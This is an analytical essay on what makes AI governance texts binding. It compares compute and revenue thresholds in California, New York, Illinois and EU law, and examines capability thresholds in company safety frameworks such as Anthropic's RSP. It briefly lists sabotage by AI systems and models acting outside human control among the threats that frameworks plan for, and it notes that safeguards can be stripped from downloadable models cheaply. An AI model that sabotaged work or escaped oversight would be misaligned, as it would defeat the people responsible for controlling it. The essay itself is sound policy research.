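# What makes an AI governance proposal specific enough to constrain behavior

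## What it means for a proposal to constrain behavior

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and promises that governments and firms use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models above a computing threshold set in law (the definition varies by law). The worry is that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act outside human control. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 101 relevant instruments in places that host no frontier developer. These contain 382 provisions, only 22 percent of them in binding law. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies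 that published or updated their own safety policies in 2025.

Counting texts does not show whether any developer trained, tested or released a model differently because of one.

### Constraint and signal

A text constrains an actor when it causes the actor to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to hold back from something it would have done. Constraint is harder to see than compliance because it depends on what the actor would have done if nobody had adopted the text. For example, if a company already tests each new model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers and then signs a pledge to do so, it will comply fully without changing its behavior.

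*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states may comply with treaties only because the treaties require little of them. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise choose to sign treaties that are easy to keep. A better measure than compliance is what the paper calls depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

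Downs and colleagues also modelled how much enforcement a deeper treaty needs. Two states each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to suspend forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. Those figures depend on the parameters they chose, and a regulator facing a company is in a different position from two equal states. Still, the general relation probably carries over, so the further a rule moves an actor from its preferred course, the heavier the penalty for a breach has to be.

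For AI, the hard part is estimating what a developer would have done anyway. One rough method is to assume it would have kept doing what it did on the day the text appeared, but this can miss constraints that take hold later. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding by the legislature that the major developers had already set up safety frameworks voluntarily. By this method, the duty to have a framework changed little for them. Yet a company under commercial pressure might have dropped its framework a year later, and if the law stops it from doing so, the law constrains it from that moment. Another method is to compare what companies do in different jurisdictions. Lidiard and colleagues at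 GovAI, a research institute, reported in June 2026 that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. That is a real difference in behavior, but companies can have commercial as well as legal reasons for it.

A signal is a statement that shows an intention or a position but leaves the actor free to do what it would have done anyway. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender will lose money, political support or reputation by backing down. A company can send such a signal by making a public promise, spending money on testing facilities at the outset, taking on later expenses such as continuing checks on its systems, or paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into more interpretable models. A signal becomes a constraint if the consequences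 of backing down are serious enough to change what the sender later does. Whether a statement is only a signal or also a constraint therefore depends on its effects and cannot be judged from its wording alone.

Signals can matter even when they never reach that point. Regulators, competitors and a company's own staff can learn from a published policy what the company considers dangerous, and can quote the policy back to it. A policy can also serve as a draft for a law. Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that voluntary commitments let companies test a scheme in practice and build agreement around it before regulators take it up. Something like this happened in California, where the legislature took a practice that companies had begun on their own and ordered large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,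 Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits the California law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy.

### The kinds of text

Proposals about frontier AI mostly take one of five forms.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts or agencies can enforce. SB 53 is one, and so is the European Union's AI Act of 2024.
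- A code of practice spells out how to meet a broader duty. Developers can sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act.
- A company safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model turns out to have a stated capability.
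- A voluntary pledge is a promise that companies make without legal compulsion, often at a government's request. The White House obtained eight from 15 companies in 2023. As *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts, the companies meant to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.
- A public statement, such as an open letter or a declaration of principles, announces a position and usually obliges nobody, its signers included.

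A voluntary policy can become more binding without any change to its text. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a policy that was voluntary in 2025 became a source of legal exposure in 2026. The extent of that exposure is uncertain because, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

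### Six questions

Whatever its form, a text meant to constrain someone has to answer six questions:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What sets off the duty?
3. What must the bound party then do?
4. How can outsiders check?
5. What does a breach cost?
6. Who can change the text?

The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom devised a grammar for breaking rules into parts, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes: who the rule governs, whether they must or may act, what the action is, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't comply (the "or else"). The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) treats the "or else" as another rule nested inside the main one, so a penalty needs its own actor. In SB 53, that actor is California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the civil penalty. If the Attorney General never sues, no one pays the penalty, however high its maximum.

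Crawford and Ostrom don't list checking and amendment as separate elements. They should be separate here because a frontier developer often knows far more about its models than anyone outside, and when the rule is a safety framework, the developer also wrote it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of the laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" and notes that the companies revise those commitments unilaterally.

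Scholars disagree about how much compliance depends on penalties. Those whom Downs and colleagues criticized blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and changed circumstances, and they preferred transparency and help to punishment. If AI developers break rules for the same reasons, a clear duty and a good outside check would prevent most breaches. If Downs and colleagues are right, developers will follow a clear duty only until it becomes burdensome, and after that their compliance will depend on the penalty.

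### One sentence made specific

No one could prove that a developer had breached the hypothetical proposal "Developers should ensure advanced models are safe," because no one could establish what it requires.

A requirement that "developers" make their models "safe" doesn't specify who must act, by when, or what counts as safe. "Developers" might include a student with a laptop. If the clause instead covers "a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations", the threshold SB 53 uses, each company can work out whether it applies. The drafters could set a deadline by adding "before it first offers the model to anyone outside the company". They also need to narrow "safe" to something testable, such as whether the model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. They can then require a trial in which novices attempt harmless versions of the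 laboratory steps, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and forbid release while the model gives a significant advantage.

So far the company would mark its own work. The drafters therefore create an inspectorate with access to the model and the right to repeat the trial. They attach a penalty. Last, they decide who may alter all this, since a company that could rewrite the trial could pass any trial. The result reads:

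> A company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations shall run the novice trial in Annex A before it first offers the model to anyone outside the company. It shall not offer the model while the trial shows that the model gives novices a significant advantage over a search engine. At least 30 days before release it shall give the Inspectorate the full results and working access to the model, and the Inspectorate may repeat the trial. A company that breaks this clause shall pay 5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue and withdraw the model until it complies. Only the legislature may amend or suspend this clause, but the Inspectorate may revise Annex A after 60 days' public notice.

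The clause answers all six questions, but almost every answer involved a tradeoff. The vague sentence covered every danger, while the clause covers only one and doesn't address hacking or the company's internal use of the model. It also doesn't apply to a developer that stays just under the computing threshold. Even where the clause applies, it may not constrain behavior. It changes no one's conduct if every covered company already runs such a trial and would hold back a model that failed. And if the Inspectorate cannot hire biologists, its right to repeat the trial is of little use.

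### Obligation, precision and delegation

The theory behind these questions comes from the study of international law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, wanted to describe how law-like an arrangement is without first settling what law "really" is, and they did it with three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor, whose conduct is then open to scrutiny under legal rules and procedures. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and each can vary independently of the others. Their examples cover all eight combinations of high and low:

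| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna ozone convention (1985) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) |
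| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven |

The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act wrote moderately precise terms but stated explicitly that they were not legally binding. The European competition rules were binding treaty law written in very general language, which the European courts and the Commission developed into a detailed body of law over the years. An arrangement can also change over time. The ozone regime began with a binding convention that urged states to act, and it acquired precise rules two years later.

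The three dimensions are not fully independent. Abbott and colleagues concede that strong delegation, such as a court with power to decide cases, almost never accompanies low obligation. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision can also limit delegation, because detailed definitions leave a court less to decide. For this reason, the United States pressed in 1998 for exact definitions of each crime to limit the authority of the planned International Criminal Court. Vagueness is often deliberate too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early application of the three dimensions to AI, argues that softer arrangements are quick to agree and easy to adapt, but that their central flaw is weaker pressure to comply.

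The six questions map only roughly onto the dimensions. Precision covers who, when and what, and delegation covers much of checking and amendment. Obligation determines whether a breach has legal consequences, and an escape clause (a provision that lets the bound party suspend or weaken its duty under stated conditions) lowers obligation. The size of the penalty plays little part in the dimensions because Abbott and colleagues rejected the idea that law needs a central enforcer. They also deliberately left effects out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves compliance, which means a highly legalized text may constrain nobody. They give the example of a road where drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 doesn't change their speed, but a sign reading "drive slowly" brings them down to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean ten below normal. They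 add that an actor can usually read a vague rule in its own favor when no outside body has authority to interpret it, which matters a good deal for AI.

Texts on AI show the same independence. Schwab and colleagues coded 94 provisions as "must" requirements, most of them outside hard law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI. Some soft-law texts still have practical force. None of the study's five financial-sector instruments creates a statutory duty, but the researchers coded 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable because a supervisor can raise the matter with a licensed firm at their next contact. Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI, but an interviewee told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An interviewee in the Chilean case said that industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation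 on AI transparency, but that chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Recommendations were coded as enforceable based on the powers of the body that issued them, not on observations of what firms did, and the accounts from Japan and Chile each come from one person. More importantly for frontier AI, the few sectoral provisions that apply to the underlying model are all unenforceable. The supervisors with real leverage oversee banks and hospitals that use AI, and a bank's regulator can do little to the company that trained the model.

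The developers' own frameworks are weaker. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The frameworks often qualified the most serious steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate." The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

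On paper, then, a text's precision does not determine whether it binds anyone. It is less clear whether this holds for frontier developers under pressure. Anthropic's promise to pause under stated conditions was among the more specific in the industry, and the company later dropped it. Answering the question requires evidence on whether more exact wording would have made a company keep such a promise, and whether an official with a loosely worded power can stop a release that a detailed promise could not prevent.

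## How a rule names the companies and people it binds

A declaration that "industry should test its models for dangerous capabilities" gives no particular company a duty. A company that releases an untested model can reply that industry as a whole does plenty of testing, and so can each of its competitors. Promises made on behalf of "the international community" have the same defect, because a government that does nothing has broken no promise of its own.

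For a rule to bind a company, an outsider has to be able to identify that company as one the rule covers. The company also needs the power to do what the rule demands. A bank that rents a language model over the internet can stop using it but can't retrain it, so a rule telling banks to remove a model's knowledge of pathogens would achieve nothing. Finally, somebody, such as a regulator or a court, must be able to demand an explanation from the company and act if the explanation is poor. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 AI companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Each signer is easy to identify and could do what it promised, but the commitments are voluntary and no official can enforce them.

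Drafters can still bind a group if they specify which member is responsible for it. When several organizations build a model together, the European Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as responsible, according to the law firm Freshfields. New York instead defines a "person" to include a joint venture and any nongovernmental group "acting in concert", so lacking a common legal form does not exempt partners from its law.

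### The definitions in four laws

SB 53 sorts companies first by the computing power used in training and then by revenue. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

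SB 53 requires only large developers to write and follow a safety framework, but every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. CSIS describes the law too narrowly, as covering large developers alone. The civil penalty does apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its report breaks the law but faces no sanction unless another law imposes one.

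New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same words as California's law. The current official text, New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same two lines and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the legislature first set a floor of $100 million in computing costs and included distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs), then removed both provisions in March 2026 in favor of California's language. Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

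In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the computing threshold only creates a presumption. The legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, and the provider takes on extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

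| Law | Computing line | Who carries the heavier duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | January 2027, with some duties later |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | Providers of models above the line, plus any the Commission designates | August 2025 |

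A provider can try to rebut the EU presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, which must provide evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because safeguards are part of what the law requires for such a model. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

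The EU's scope is relative to the state of the art. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might have been among the most advanced in 2024, and its maker might now be able to show that it no longer is. In California, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier model however far it falls behind newer models.

### Working out which side of the line a model is on

Training consists of running text through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token (a word or part of a word), each parameter needs about two operations on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust it. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the total number of operations C is roughly

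C = 6ND.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is six times the EU's threshold and 60 percent of California's. Doubling the parameters to a trillion gives 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number used per token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion at a time, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

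| Model, each trained on 20 trillion tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion parameters, dense | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, dense | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion in use per token | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A company can also calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips, so a company would not use that much computation by accident.

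The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could have a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. SB 53 does not specify a method or a margin of error.

### Where a computing line fails

The simple formula leaves out computing after the first large training run, and developers now do a good deal of it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. California, New York and Illinois all count computing for reinforcement learning, but their definitions don't specify whether that includes generating the attempts or only the updates that follow. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, four-fifths of it on generating attempts. The total is above the states' threshold if generating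 attempts counts and well below it if only the updates count. The EU guidelines are clearer, since as a general rule they count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. They include computing used to generate private training data, even samples the developer throws away, but leave out separate models used to score the answers.

None of the four laws counts inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions after release. Reasoning models get much of their ability from working longer on each question, which adds nothing to the computing used in training. Maldonado points out that two equally capable models can therefore fall under different rules.

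Distillation creates a larger gap. A company might use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then train a small one on its outputs using a hundredth as many. The EU guidelines expressly exclude the computing used to train the large model from the small model's total. In California, the company would still be a frontier developer because of its large model, but the small one would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without the report required for the large one. A rival that built a similar model from the large model's public answers might have no duties at all. New York's abandoned clause would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. CSIS thinks legislators added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025, and dropped it because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that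 the clause would miss. That is a reason to broaden the clause rather than drop it.

When someone fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, after somebody else built it, it may be unclear who the developer is. The Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most modifications will not reach. For the 6 × 10²⁵ model above, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model can take far less compute than either amount, so a person could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

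The state laws produce a similar result in a different way. California and New York count both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a *model's* computing total, but they define a frontier *developer* as a person or company that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. The exclusion makes sense for most of these companies because they can't redesign the model, but it makes less sense for a company that substantially changes the model's behavior with a modest amount of further training.

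The revenue test counts affiliates, so a parent company cannot escape it by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But an affiliate is a company under common control, and none of the three states' definitions explains how much influence amounts to control. An investor that supplies most of a laboratory's money and chips in return for a minority stake may not count as an affiliate. Revenue also lags behind capability. A start-up could raise $3 billion and spend it on a training run before it had a product to sell, and it would not be a large developer until the year after its sales passed $500 million. California's legislature widened this gap in 2025 by raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, which California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

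A rule can name foreign developers more easily than it can be enforced against them. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including as a download, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A foreign company that posts its model's weights online for New Yorkers to copy would probably be covered, because the law counts making a model available for copying as deployment. But if the company has no office, customers or assets in the United States, a judgment from a New York court may have little effect on it. New York's and Illinois's definitions of a "person" extend only to nongovernmental organizations, so neither law would cover a model trained by a foreign government's laboratory. The EU's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities.

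It can also be hard for an outsider to tell which developers are over the line. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the EU and state lines. It concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI, but that conclusion is weak because developers often keep their training compute secret. The list contains only models whose compute somebody has managed to estimate, so a company missing from it may be far above the line. New York and Illinois partly solve this problem by requiring each large developer to file a statement of its identity, offices and main owners. Unlike SB 53, both states' laws also have the responsible agency publish a list of the developers that have filed.

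### The case for the line, and ways to move it

Four legislatures chose training compute as their measure despite its many gaps, and the best argument for it is timing. A company has to plan its computing in advance, but nobody can test what a model can do before it exists. The EU relies on this advance planning. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations, and the guidelines call for an estimate before the large training run begins. The state definitions likewise cover a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. A capability test would leave a company unsure of its status until late in training, when it has already spent the money.

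The Commission calls the amount of computing used in training an imperfect proxy for capability but prefers it for now, because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. A small company with a short training run can see at once that the extra duties don't apply to it.

These are good arguments for using computing power to decide whom to examine, but much weaker ones for using it as the final test of whose models are dangerous. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ threshold, which comes from a 2023 executive order issued when no model on the market had reached it. She cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover hundreds. But the heavier state duties fall on companies, not models.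 If the same ten companies train most of the 200 models, the revenue threshold will keep the group of large developers small, though each will have more models to report on.

Proposals for keeping the threshold current differ mainly in who would change it and what it would measure. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes a definition that a legislature writes into a statute from one that an agency sets by regulation. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could determine its status before training starts and whether outsiders could verify it, but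 only the legislature can change the definition. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds itself and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The definition would cover models that gain those capabilities through distillation or long reasoning, since it would no longer depend on how a model got them. But it would lose the early warning that a compute threshold provides, unless the center kept one as a first filter.

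A rule can also classify companies instead of models. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply frontier regulation to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. This test would cover the start-up with $3 billion and no sales, and it would count a company's experiments, reinforcement learning and distilled models because they all appear in the same budget. Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, would similarly cover a developer that spent over $5 million in computing on a model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. A spending test still misses an outsider who cheaply distills or fine-tunes a leading model, and accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

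On paper, the EU's combination looks the most robust of those enacted, because a number identifies companies early and an official can then add those it wrongly leaves out or remove those it wrongly includes. But the rule's scope depends partly on the Commission's willingness to use its powers. A small company with a dangerous distilled model has no extra duties under the designation rule until the Commission acts, while a company above 10²⁶ in California has them automatically.

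### Naming someone inside the company

Even a rule that identifies a company precisely can leave unclear who in the company decides when its safety and product teams disagree about a release. A company might promise that it "will consider delaying deployment if evaluations raise concerns". It keeps that promise if anyone there briefly thinks about a delay. It might instead promise that its chief safety officer shall decide in writing, within ten days of a failed evaluation, whether the release may go ahead, and shall send the decision to the board. An employee or auditor can then ask for the document, and if it doesn't exist, the officer has failed to do their job. The officer may still approve every release, but it will be clear who made the decision.

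The state laws are loose by this standard. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its framework, but doesn't require it to give any particular officer the power to stop a release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill behind the current law, requires each large developer to name three contacts. But the main contact is responsible only for receiving the government's inquiries, so a company could give the job to a junior lawyer.

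Illinois comes closest to requiring a company to put someone in charge of compliance. In the engrossed version of SB 315, an earlier stage than the signed act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for complying. This doesn't explicitly oblige the company to appoint anyone, but an auditor who found nobody in charge would have to say so in the report, and a redacted copy goes to the public. Because the bill says "empowerment", the auditor could also ask whether the officer has the authority to overrule a colleague who wants to release a model.

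California's law does involve the board in one respect. A large developer must give safety staff a way to anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report, which would make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know.

### Naming an agency

Governments write the same soft verbs into their own duties. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. The office "shall" set up a channel for incident reports, "shall" review the reports developers send, and must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders. Anyone can check whether it did these things. But the office "shall consider" passing reports to the Attorney General and "may consider" asking companies for further information, such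 as their safety frameworks. It would comply even if it considered both and did neither. Some discretion is sensible, because nobody can list in advance which reports a prosecutor should see. The act could have kept that discretion and still made the duty checkable by requiring the office to record its reasons for not passing a report on.

Like a company, an agency needs the means to do its job. New York charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and Illinois's engrossed bill has a similar fee. SB 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It does not charge developers a fee to pay for the people who would read those reports.

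## Capability thresholds that set off a duty

Training compute is a poor guide to which safeguards a particular model needs, so company safety frameworks tie their main duties to a capability threshold, which is a stated level of a dangerous ability. These duties are usually if-then commitments. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put a safeguard in place and hold the model back until that safeguard is ready.

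### Karnofsky's worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, described one such commitment in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He set the threshold, which he called a tripwire, at the ability to coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he roughly suggested that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

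If a model reaches that level, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Commitments tied to capability thresholds appeal partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects such models next year expects strong safeguards to be required then, while someone who doubts they will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than some tests.

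Testing for a dangerous capability is the hard part. In the ideal test, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, with and without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. The closest is a novice trial on harmless laboratory tasks. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, which would show where advice helps most and supply questions for automated tests. The easiest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

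Answering questions is easier than guiding a weapons project, so a model that answers badly probably can't guide one, but a model that answers well may or may not be able to. Many of the later problems with thresholds follow from this asymmetry.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires several decisions between a feared event and a working safeguard, and Anthropic makes nearly all of them.

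Setting capability thresholds begins with choosing which threats to plan for. The current list in Anthropic's RSP covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave out cyber risks. If a threat has no threshold, even an alarming test result can't cross one.

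Next, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose wording to describe the threat, and the board approves it. They could describe the wrong ability, or describe the right one so loosely that any finding would fit.

Staff then test the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. A test run with too little effort can make a capable model look safe. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. A test can also overstate a model's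 abilities if the model has memorized the answers from its training data.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the company's case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The chief executive is therefore one of the two people who decide whether the evidence calls for a delay, and would also have to explain that delay to customers and investors.

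Finally, engineers have to build the safeguard and run it wherever people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure at this step. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against bioweapons requests in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' traffic until April 2026, even though the company had named the threat, written a threshold, tested for it and accepted the duty.

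### The wording on biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to designing a novel weapon of this kind. Footnotes define some of these words but not others.

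| Words in the threshold | What the policy adds | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "basic technical backgrounds" (CB-1) | For example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Yes, through the choice of participants |
| "significantly help" (CB-1) | Nothing | No. A trial can measure the help, but someone must decide how much is significant |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" (CB-1) | Nothing | No |
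| "well-resourced team" (CB-2) | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Mostly |
| Work that would "otherwise" need a leading specialist (CB-2) | Compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 | Partly, if a control group uses only 2023 tools |
| "small number" of such specialists (CB-2) | For example, hundreds | No, experts would have to estimate it |
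| "functionally substitute" (CB-2) | The team could do everything from design to release | No, because nobody can safely run the whole process |

Although it appears in a footnote, the 2023 baseline is important because it stays fixed. If testers instead compared each new model with the AI already on the market, each model might add only a little help over the one before, and the measured help could stay small while the total grew large.

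The adverbs in these thresholds have changed over the years but are no more exact. In October 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "meaningfully assist" with these weapons, and the Mythos 5.1 system card still paraphrases CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help". Karnofsky's 10 percent shows that a threshold can include a number. A company could also define help as significant if it doubles the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. Either figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but an outsider could check a finding against it.

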